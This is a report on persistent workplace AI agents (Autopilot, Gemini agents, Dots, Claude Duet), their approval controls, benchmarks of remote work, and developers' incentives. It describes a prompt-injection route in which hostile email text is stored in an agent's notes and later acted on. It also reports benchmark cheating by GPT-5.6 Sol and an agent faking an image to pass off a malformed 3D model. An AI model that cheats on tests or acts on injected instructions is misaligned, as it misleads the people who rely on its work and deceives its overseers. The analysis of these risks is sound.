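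Autopilot first reads the past 30 days of emails, meetings, chats and files that its user can access, without sending or changing anything, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？* (2026). It then proposes a plan and starts work once the user approves. In Microsoft's main example, the user assigns it an evaluation of suppliers. Autopilot works backwards from the deadline to set a schedule, prepares the meetings and asks the people involved for progress reports. Colleagues can also give it work by mentioning it in a Teams discussion.

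Google went furthest in treating the agent as a member of staff. The Gemini agent that it announced on 8 October can have its own email address, calendar and file storage, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals Gemini Agents*. It also gets an entry in the company directory, and the system logs its actions under its own name instead of an employee's, according to Wprost's *Gemini pracuje jak kolega z zespołu. Google pokazuje agenta AI dla firm*. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said it could work as one person's assistant, as a member of a team, or in a role such as "an analyst in your finance department". The last use, as described, is very close to a drop-in remote worker. When announced, the agent was available only in a private preview.

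### Following one Dot

Developers were also selling persistent agents to individuals. Google called Gemini Spark "your 24/7 personal AI agent". Meta introduced Muse in September, and people downloaded it millions of times. On 29 September OpenAI announced Dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had said that week it would withhold a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns (Scribner, 2026, *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*).

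Suppose a freelance journalist connects a Dot, one of OpenAI's always-on AI agents, to his email and accounting software and tells it to make sure he gets paid for everything he publishes. He also sets some boundaries, and the Dot works out what to do next, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*. He can see which tasks are in progress, scheduled or completed.

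While he is busy with something else, the Dot reads his connected accounts. OpenAI calls this proactive research. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes the limits from OpenAI's help pages. The Dot can read permitted sources and save private notes, but its research tools can't directly send messages, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. Neither the user's settings nor the Dot can lift these limits. In this case, the Dot finds an editor's email confirming that an article has appeared, finds no invoice for it, and makes a note.

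Preparing the invoice goes beyond research, so the rules for actions apply. A Dot has built-in rules about when to act alone and when to ask. Its user can add Custom Rules that specify which actions the Dot may take on its own, which need approval and which it may never take (Digital Trends, 2026). If the journalist requires approval for anything sent to a client, the Dot drafts the invoice, messages him in ChatGPT, Slack or Teams, and sends the invoice once he agrees.

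Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* relays OpenAI's example of an early tester whose Dot noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. OpenAI chose this anecdote to sell the product, so it can't show how often a Dot would miss a forgotten invoice or bill someone who had already paid.

The read-only limit is a sensible precaution against prompt injection, because a hidden instruction in an email can't make the Dot send anything while it is only reading. The protection may be weaker later, because the Dot could copy part of the hostile text into its notes and use them during assigned work, when it has a browser and can send messages. The usual safety checks would still apply to its actions. But users can't currently view or edit a Dot's individual memories, so the journalist would have trouble finding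 the source of the problem.

### Where Duet differs

Anthropic's Claude Duet, released on 21 October to a waiting list of US subscribers, does many of the same things for professionals and small-business owners. According to The Indian Express, it prepares a morning briefing, checks its users' accounts every few hours, and contacts them only when something needs their attention or approval. Like a Dot, it has a cloud computer and a browser.

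The two companies restrict the agents in different ways. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) sets out Duet's rules, which also apply to its background work.

| | Dot | Duet |
|---|---|---|
| Work without a prompt | Reads permitted sources and saves private notes | Checks accounts every few hours and prepares briefings |
| Limits on that work | Research tools can only read and take notes | The same approval rules as for other work |
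| Actions that need approval | Depends on built-in rules and the user's own rules | Includes payments, deletions, new accounts and potentially sensitive messages |
| Actions barred even with approval | Anything the user has blocked | Includes trading securities, moving money between bank accounts and entering someone else's account |
| Memory | No viewing or editing of single memories; a reset deletes them all | Lasts until the user deletes the history or resets the memory |

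Duet's approval request shows the proposed action, its destination and its content, including the recipients of a message. The request runs outside the model, so text on a web page can't trigger an approval. A separate automated check, similar to the critic Google built for Chrome, assesses whether each action matches what the user wanted.

Anthropic's ban on trading and bank transfers protects users better than approval requests do, because it doesn't depend on their attention. Anthropic called approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without thinking, "a serious issue" and said it would keep adjusting how often Duet asks for approval. But the ban also prevents a small firm from giving Duet a job that includes moving money between its accounts. Duet can still make purchases through the payment services Link and Shop Pay if the user approves each one.

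Approval rules also vary between products from the same company. Outside Duet, a user can ask Claude to reply to an email in Gmail, and Claude can send the reply without showing it to the user first, according to 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*. A firm that wants to know what its agents may do therefore has to check each product's settings and can't rely on the developer's reputation for caution.

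### Compared with a remote employee

The best-equipped of these agents resemble remote employees in several respects. They have a computer and a memory of earlier work, and they can work at night. Google's and Microsoft's versions also have an identity that colleagues can contact and auditors can trace. In November, Anthropic added Claude Meetings, which brings Claude into a Google Meet call as a visible participant that takes notes and answers questions.

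Personal agents are less like employees. OpenAI calls a Dot "an extension of you", and a person's first Dot works on their behalf. In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, Reynar (2026) objected that a vendor's email with a new renewal date must also reach the other people who act on it. Reynar was writing for a company that sells workflow automation, but the objection is fair. If a salesperson's agent learns that a customer will pay late, the finance department needs to know too. OpenAI's ChatGPT Space, a workspace that teams share with their Dots, may help.

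Websites can also block agents while still admitting people. Shortly after Meta released Muse, Amazon blocked it from its shopping site, citing privacy and security risks, The Indian Express reported. Amazon's chief executive had earlier indicated that the company was in talks with other firms that wanted to run shopping agents, so it may object more to agents it has no agreement with than to agents in general. The claim that a computer-using agent can operate any software a person can use therefore doesn't hold where a business blocks agents. If a haulier blocked agents from its delivery-tracking site, the invoice agent would have to ask a clerk to look up the delivery.

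Microsoft charges for Autopilot in credits, on top of the Copilot licence. It estimates that sorting email uses 5,000 to 10,000 credits in a month of 20 working days, drafting replies and tracking progress uses 15,000 to 25,000, and running several jobs all day uses more than 40,000. The charge therefore rises with the workload, whereas a human clerk costs much the same in a busy month as in a quiet one. At 40,000 credits a month, an agent uses 2,000 a day. If the firm had set a limit of 25,000, the agent would reach it halfway through the thirteenth working day, and both its automated work and its monitoring would stop. Mynavi News advises firms to plan for people to take over when this happens.

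The agents' judgement is harder to assess. Anthropic calls judgement Duet's distinguishing feature, but acknowledges that Duet can misread a thread or get the urgency of something wrong. This is a serious weakness in an agent that decides when to interrupt its user. If it wrongly dismisses a customer's complaint, the clerk doesn't see the mistake and can't correct it, as they could with a bad letter from a chatbot.

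People also remain responsible for what these agents do. Microsoft gives every Autopilot its own identity and a responsible human administrator. The identity lets a firm trace a threatening letter to the agent that sent it, but only a person can be held accountable for it.

### A standing assignment is more than a long task

A sceptic could argue that persistence changes very little. Each time the outer loop runs, the model receives a prompt, does some bounded work and stops. On this view, a persistent agent is only a chatbot prompted on a schedule, and its assignment is a line of text in a database.

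The sceptic is right about some uses. One of OpenAI's examples is a Dot that reviews a calendar every morning and reports the day's events. This is an assigned task, the lowest grade of goal-directedness, and it can repeat daily for a year without becoming more goal-directed.

Other assignments require more than repetition. Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) invites users to set both "goals and routines". A daily email on the status of a product launch is a routine, and "keeping a procurement process on track" is a goal. Users can't list the steps for that goal in advance, because the steps depend on which supplier misses a deadline. The agent has to notice the problem, decide that it matters and create a task to deal with it. Its memory of what has already failed should affect what it tries next. If the system under test is the model and its harness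 together, as proposed in the opening section, the goal belongs to that system even though the model is given the goal anew on every run.

That is the second grade, a standing assignment. It goes beyond a single task because the agent has to keep finding work that serves the goal. Whether the products pursue such goals with any consistency has to be judged by how they behave, not by how companies advertise them.

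Dots are near the top of the second grade. OpenAI says the magic is when a Dot delivers work "sometimes before you even think to ask". Nobody assigned the tester's forgotten invoice, so the Dot arguably found its own task, but it only inferred a means to something the tester plainly already wanted, which was to be paid. That inference could still be wrong, for instance if the tester, a journalist, had written the article for a friend's magazine and never meant to charge for it. When he approves the invoice, he therefore also confirms the Dot's guess about what he wants. To reach the third grade, a system would have to pursue an outcome that serves nobody's assignment, and no product described here is advertised as doing that.

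### What approval leaves open

Approval rules limit what an agent may do without permission, but they don't change its goal, so an agent that is refused one action can look for another. Suppose a manager tells an agent to keep receivables low and requires approval for every email. The agent still reads every account it can open, decides which customers to chase and drafts the letters. If the manager rejects a letter as too harsh, the agent can propose a milder one or a shorter payment term, as a good clerk would. Duet does a small version of this when its filter blocks a message. It can remove the sensitive details and submit the revised message for approval.

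Approval also covers only what the agent proposes, so if the agent overlooks a dispute, the manager gets no request to review. A manager who reviews forty letters one at a time may also find each acceptable without noticing that the agent has started to press the firm's oldest customers as hard as its worst ones.

A firm that wants a narrower agent has to limit the agent's assignment or access. OpenAI's July product, Presence, limits both. Each deployment starts with a specific job, such as resolving billing issues, and the agent gets only the knowledge and system access that the job requires. OpenAI's Decisions API, announced with Dots, is narrower still. A business supplies a fixed set of outcomes, such as approving or rejecting a request, and the AI chooses among them. An AI limited this way has little room to pursue goals, but it also can't do much of a remote worker's job.

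A standing assignment continues until someone ends it. Resetting a Dot deletes its conversations, saved memories and scheduled tasks. Disconnecting an application from a Dot or Duet stops new access but does not delete what the agent has already stored. A manager who disconnects the ledger may believe the agent has stopped working on receivables, when it still has stored information about who owes the firm money and access to the firm's email.

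## How much of a remote worker's job can the agents do?

Nobody has measured how well an agent does a whole job, which a manager would need to know before leaving receivables to one for weeks. Researchers have measured parts of jobs, and agents have improved very fast on some of them. In November 2026 the best agent completed 41% of a set of paid freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who first did them, up from 2.5% a year earlier. But in the same month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, sets for its employees. The two results are compatible because agents in the freelance test are given everything they need to know, which usually isn't the case in a job.

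### Whole freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on work that clients had already paid people to do. The index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Freelancers on the marketplace Upwork supplied the projects, and the researchers cut an initial 550 to 240, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files, the professional's finished work, and the time and money it took. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some very large projects raised the mean to 28.9 hours and about $633.

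One client, for example, wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, plus realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. The agent receives the brief and files and produces a deliverable. Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

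At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Almost half of the failed projects were poor quality, and over a third were incomplete, such as videos that stopped early. In some, a house changed shape between views. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* reports that its successor, Fable 5.2, led the 10 November ranking with 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 followed at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. The gap between second and third place is about one project, but Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be luck.

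The Center for AI Safety claims that the score doubles every three months. The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year, which is about four doublings and so fits the claim. This pace can't continue for long, because one more doubling would bring the score to 83%, and the maximum is 100%.

The testers also gave the agents more resources. At launch, each agent had a budget of $30 per project. By July the testers allowed up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor where needed, and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that they also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work as a demanding client would, because the working agents overrated their own work. These changes are fair, since a firm would also use the best available setup, but they account for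 some of the rise. The $150 budget is also three-quarters of what the median client paid a person.

The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client and those whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Collecting unpaid invoices would be excluded for both reasons, because an agent has to correspond with customers and it takes weeks to find out whether its letters worked. The 41% is therefore a share of only the remote work that one person can specify in a document and another can finish alone.

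### Documents and desktop workflows

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on shorter pieces of professional work, mostly documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Experts compare a model's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI launched the test in September 2025, the experts rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half the comparisons. A month later, the best agent passed 2.5% of the freelance projects. The models hadn't changed much in between, so nearly all of the difference came from the tasks and the standard for passing them.

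In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests and a third, APEX-Agents. They expected progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but found the tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. Even high scores would therefore not imply that AI could do all the work of a profession.

OSWorld 2.0 tests how well agents operate ordinary software through its screen (see the section on computer use). It has 108 professional workflows, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and the agents work on 31 imitation websites. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that agents take more than 250 steps per task on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original version, and that most tasks require moving information between at least two applications or services.

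When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the workflows. In September, CFi.CN's *GPT-6Astra发布 AI加速替代数字劳动力* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a completion rate of 72.6%, but didn't specify which of the benchmark's two scores it was quoting. Binary accuracy counts only workflows that the agent finished correctly, while partial accuracy gives credit for the parts it got right. A figure as high as 72.6% is probably partial accuracy, which would mean it can't be compared directly with the 20.6% from June.

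An agent's partial and binary scores can be very far apart. Suppose each workflow has ten checks. An agent that passes seven of them every time has a partial score of 70% and a binary score of zero. Another agent that completes 70% of the workflows perfectly and does nothing in the rest scores 70% on both. An agent that opens the right customer's account and finds the right invoice but records the wrong payment would earn most of the partial credit, even though the clerk would have to find and undo the mistake.

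Results also depend on the tools the agent can use. The main official results come from agents that could only use the screen, mouse and keyboard. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that could also run commands, which is often quicker and more reliable than clicking. Some tasks require the agent to ask a person for information or permission. In the *LongHorizon-Harness* experiment, the same model ran both the agent and the simulated person, who was easier to deal with than a real customer or manager would be.

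### Length of task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. It gives each model tasks, mostly in software, that it has timed skilled people doing, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance is one half. The 12 hours that Anthropic cited for Claude Opus 4.6 is a horizon of this kind, so at that length the model failed about as often as it succeeded.

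A firm usually needs a success rate above 50%. A model with a horizon of 16 hours and b = 1 would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks and 98% of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes.

METR's measurements have reached the limit of its tasks. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". When a model passes nearly all the long tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is longer than the tasks, but not by how much. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to write each one and then time skilled people who spend days on it.

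Cheating makes the estimates even harder to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other publicly released model METR had tested under the same conditions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Counting these attempts as failures may understate what the model could have done honestly, while counting them as successes overstates the work it can do for an employer.

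Outside software, the time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. Agents finished coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. METR fits its curve on the assumption that agents succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. An agent with a 16-hour horizon in software may therefore be unable to do a ten-minute task from another part of the same job.

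### Work inside the laboratories

AI developers have the most detailed figures on agents doing real work because they can study their own staff. These figures are self-reported, and OpenAI and Anthropic both used AI to produce some of them. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents succeeded, without human help, on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, it estimated that success rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

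Success varied widely by type of work. The figures below come from OpenAI, except those for technical questions and training environments, which come from the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of research task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
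| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models | 25% |

A change in what researchers delegate could raise the overall success rate without any improvement in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and inference code, and monitoring rises from a fifth of the tasks to two-fifths. Overall success then rises from about 36% to 47%, although the agents are no better at either. Something like this may have happened. OpenAI wrote in September that agents' work on technical help and monitoring, the tasks they do best, had grown notably since January. But it also found that researchers were delegating more complex work, which would lower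 the rate. The agents have very probably improved, but it is hard to tell by how much.

The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome the AI classifier couldn't determine. Those tasks may have gone worse than average, in which case the published rates are too high.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in August measures running time. eWeek points out that it equals 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight hours of human labour, including the time of sub-agents that other agents start. Four agents running in parallel for a little over six hours each would produce that total. By October the figure had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, a slightly different measure.

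OpenAI's researchers seem to value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep the best coding agents. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. Respondents to the first survey didn't actually have to give up any staff, and OpenAI's employees are not neutral. But the second poll compares an agent directly with a person, and its result is too one-sided to dismiss.

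Both polls were about help for a researcher who still leads the work. High-level planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote. Researchers said that people came up with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. Some also complained that the agents lack "research taste", a sense of which results matter and which ideas deserve an experiment.

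Anthropic said in September 2026 that, by its R&D Automation Index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and their judgements of who led a piece of work are easier to dispute than the completion of a task.

According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, TheZvi's commentary on Anthropic's newest models, the outside evaluator METR estimated in November that AI speeds up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a sign of danger, and TheZvi objected to the company's decision that it had not crossed the relevant threshold. The estimate covers one company that builds agents, and firms in other industries shouldn't expect a similar speedup.

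Researchers at Princeton and their partners, including the UK's AI Security Institute, got a less favourable result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how they gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for model use and computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

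The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then abandoned them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of trying something else. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. Leaving it unspent would lower their score on Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, which is the share of a system's abilities that it applies to a goal.

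Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Newer models might do better. But the agents had days to work and plenty of money, so a lack of resources can't explain the failure.

### Use outside the laboratories

Most people who could use these agents don't. According to figures published in August 2026, 98% of OpenAI's staff used Codex, compared with 17% of subscribers in organisations and under 1% of individuals. OpenAI's staff have unusual advantages, because they don't pay for their own usage, they work near the engineers who built the product, and much of their work is software, where agents are strongest. The gap could shrink as other firms learn to use agents, but it may also exist because most office work isn't much like OpenAI's.

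Upwork, the source of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, is a good place to look for early signs of replacement. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Clients were therefore buying a lot of human work along with the AI. This doesn't rule out losses elsewhere, since a client who gets a logo from a chatbot may never post a job. Both companies also benefit from an optimistic account.

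### Why a high score doesn't make a job replaceable

Epoch AI tested six models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results to the same standard as human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). All six failed to meet that standard, including two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. One of them, Fable 5.2, had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In February an Epoch researcher had tried to automate his own job and found that AI failed every task.

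The improvement is real, but the 65% score again includes partial credit for unfinished work. A colleague who reliably did two-thirds of what each task required would create work for someone else.

#### Missing context

The models Epoch tested had to gather context for themselves. In a typical benchmark, the brief contains what the agent needs, because the test's makers removed projects that couldn't stand alone. A firm's knowledge is scattered across old emails and people's heads. A clerk might know, for example, that one customer's finance director is in hospital and that the sales team is about to sign a large contract with another. An agent without those facts could write a good reminder letter but send it to the wrong customer. Access to email and chat helps, but the important fact may not be written down.

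#### Learning on the job

The tests described here start each project afresh, so they can't show whether an agent would make fewer mistakes after several months in a job, as a new clerk would. Persistent agents do keep notes, which is a kind of learning, but they have to recognise which events will matter later and find the relevant notes when they need them.

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes an assignment that would test this properly, a modest version of Suleyman's $1 million test. Fable 5.2 was told to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the writer's time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects, and read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. That is a lot of work from one request,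 but a business's success depends mostly on what happens afterwards, when customers complain or fail to renew, and it takes a year to find out whether the agent can respond to that.

#### The cost of checking

Someone has to check the agent's work. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, an agent succeeds at it 40% of the time, and the person has to redo the whole project when the agent fails. If checking takes one hour, the expected human time is 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7 hours, which is 30% less than without the agent. If checking takes four hours, the expected time is ten hours and the agent saves nothing. At a 90% success rate, the agent would halve the human time even with four hours of checking. Checking is quick when a program can test the result, which is one reason agents have spread fastest in software.

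A firm that used another agent to check the work would risk accepting projects that people would reject. The Center for AI Safety tested an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, after adjusting it to match human evaluators on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overrated the newest ones. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. An evaluator can catch that only by opening the 3D model in the right software, and the judge is weak at operating software for the same reasons as the agents it evaluates.

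#### Rare serious errors

An average success rate counts all failures equally. On the Remote Labor Index, a corrupt file and a subtly wrong floor plan each count as one failed project, though a client would notice the corrupt file at once and might build from the floor plan. Suppose an invoice agent saves a firm $5 on every letter, but one letter in 5,000 goes badly wrong, perhaps by sending a customer's records to a competitor, and costs the firm $50,000. These errors would cost an average of $10 a letter, twice the saving. A test with 240 projects would almost certainly miss an error that rare.

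People make such errors too, so a fair comparison would need their error rate. But firms know from long experience how clerks go wrong and have built their controls around that. An agent's mistake can also be more widespread than a single clerk's, because a thousand copies of the same agent can make it at once.

Despite these obstacles, agents can reduce the number of jobs before they can do all of any one job. A firm with ten clerks can give agents the routine letters, have the clerks check them, and share out the disputes, phone calls and difficult customers among the clerks. If that saves 30% of the work, the firm needs only seven clerks.

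## Why would a developer build one general worker and not many narrow tools?

The largest developers say they are working towards a single system that could do most office jobs, including a clerk's. A firm that wants seven clerks instead of ten could manage with narrower tools, such as one program that drafts reminder letters and another that matches payments to invoices, and leave the rest to its staff. But developers have strong financial reasons to sell labour in every occupation, and fairly good ones to sell it as one general worker. The incentive to let that worker act unchecked applies in fewer cases, because it depends on how much a mistake costs and who pays for it.

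### How much a roadmap proves

A roadmap is a plan that also serves as an advertisement. A company that announces a million virtual coworkers may attract engineers who have other offers and investors who want a large market, and it gets free publicity. Altman could have predicted that agents would join the workforce even if OpenAI had expected to rely on chatbot subscriptions for its revenue. He also admitted that virtual engineers would need a lot of supervision, which is better evidence of what he believed because it made the product less attractive.

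A stock-market prospectus deserves more weight than a blog post because investors can sue a company that misleads them in one, though that doesn't make it neutral. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company wants to give Claude broader, less tightly defined assignments, let it work alone for long stretches and one day run millions of copies at once. This is close to what Amodei described in 2024. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) described much of the document as Anthropic "playing the hits" for investors, and thought it played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

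Spending is better evidence of a company's plans when the money is hard to recover. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investment newsletter article, reports that nearly $450 billion of that is due by the end of 2030. No company would take on such commitments for publicity, so they show how much demand Anthropic expects. They don't show what kind of product it will sell, because a data centre can run a thousand narrow tools as easily as one general agent. Prices, training and hiring reveal more about the product.

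### Priced like a salary, billed like electricity

In March 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI planned to sell agents at three prices. Slashdot's *OpenAI Plots Charging $20,000 a Month For PhD-Level Agents* lists them as $2,000 a month for an agent for "high-income knowledge workers", $10,000 for one that develops software and $20,000 for one that does doctorate-level research. These come to $24,000, $120,000 and $240,000 a year, which look like salaries. *AI Agents*, from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, suggested that the prices would seem less steep to executives who saw the agents as productivity multipliers instead of ordinary software.

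These were reported plans, and the agents described in earlier sections were mostly sold through ordinary subscriptions or metered charges. Still, the plans show that OpenAI was considering basing its prices on the cost of hiring a person rather than the price of software.

According to the same report, OpenAI told some investors that agents could eventually bring in 20% to 25% of its revenue. That is surprisingly modest for a forecast meant to impress investors, since it leaves at least three-quarters of revenue to come from something other than agents. The Decoder added that SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had committed $3 billion to OpenAI's agents that year.

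Anthropic earned 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from usage-based sales, Franzen reported. It calls this model "pay-for-intelligence" and expects it to provide the substantial majority of revenue for the foreseeable future, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. OpenAI was also considering usage-based prices in 2025, because it was losing money on its $200 monthly plan and some subscribers used it very heavily.

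A developer that rents out an agent for $2,000 a month makes more profit if the agent finishes its work with few tokens, while one that charges for tokens earns more if the agent keeps working, whether or not the work is useful. For example, an invoice agent that rereads forty customers' records every hour costs the firm using it far more in tokens than one that reads them each morning, though it may not collect any more money. Usage-based pricing therefore gives developers a reason to want agents that run for a long time without waiting for people, and gives customers a reason to watch their bills.

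Metered use can cost as much as a salary. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 worth of agents a day at public prices, or about $12,000 in a month of 20 working days. That is more than the reported price of the software agent, although the researchers don't pay it themselves. By contrast, the consulting firm Accenture has capped its spending on Claude at $29 a month per employee, according to Cabot Wealth, with an exception for staff who charge the excess to a specific internal budget. The cap is about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's cheapest reported tier.

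Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that some other companies were also having second thoughts about their AI spending, and were looking at cheaper models or choosing more carefully which tokens to use for which tasks. In the third quarter, Anthropic's growth slowed and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown mainly to unpopular models and a strong competitor, and revenue still rose from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion in three months. Customers' efforts to save money limit what a developer can charge for a general worker, but so far they haven't stopped revenue from growing.

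### What the companies train and hire for

The environments a model practises in are a good guide to what its developer wants it to do. According to Barber and Denain in Epoch AI's newsletter, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in the following year, more than a fifth of its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion. Anthropic may not have spent that much, but other observers saw the same trend. IEEE Spectrum put the laboratories' investment in such environments in the billions, and Kourabi and Patel (2026) argued in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that major gains in capability were coming from more computation for reinforcement learning.

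Job advertisements give some idea of what these environments contain. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined openings at leading developers in early March 2026. Anthropic was hiring for a team called Universes, which builds "ultra-realistic long-horizon settings for agentic training". OpenAI was hiring researchers to train models with simulators, synthetic feedback and self-play, in which a model practises against itself. The Universes team is fairly direct evidence that Anthropic wants agents for long assignments, since a company that only wanted a tool for drafting letters would not need a realistic world in which a task takes hundreds of steps.

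The postings contain less information about the human experts whose work is used for training. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 27 openings for people to produce or label data. The other developers also rely on a lot of this work, but they tend to outsource it or hire for it less visibly.

Most of the growth was in sales. Over the previous year, the share of openings in go-to-market roles, which cover sales and related work, rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. These are shares of vacancies, so they don't show that either company was cutting research, and a single posting can lead to ten hires or none.

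Technical sales staff who help customers adopt AI rose from 5% to 11% of all openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson concluded that customers were struggling to make full use of the products. The hiring casts some doubt on the claim that agents are drop-in workers. It also gives the developers a reason to make agents more general, because the cost of these staff grows with the number of customers, and an agent that could learn to use a firm's systems by itself would need fewer of them.

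Few of the openings were for products aimed at one industry. OpenAI and Anthropic each had one engineering role for financial services add-ons, and OpenAI had three for health. If either company planned to sell a separate tool for every occupation, it would probably be hiring many more people who know those occupations. This is weak evidence, because platform jobs often serve several products, and other firms can build narrow tools on top of a developer's model.

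### The case for one general worker

Training is expensive, and a developer can spread the cost of one model over many jobs. Suppose a general agent costs $1 billion to train and $1 million to adapt to each kind of job, while a separate tool costs $10 million for each kind of job. For *n* kinds of job, the general agent costs 1,000 + *n* million dollars and the separate tools cost 10*n* million. The general agent is cheaper once it covers 112 kinds of job. If skills learned in one program carry over to others, as Anthropic and CUA-Gym found, the advantage is larger.

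This is a good argument, but only for training a general *model*. A developer can train one model and sell it inside many narrow products, each with its own tools and permissions. OpenAI does some of this with Presence, where each deployment has a specific job. The case for selling a general worker needs a reason that applies after training has finished.

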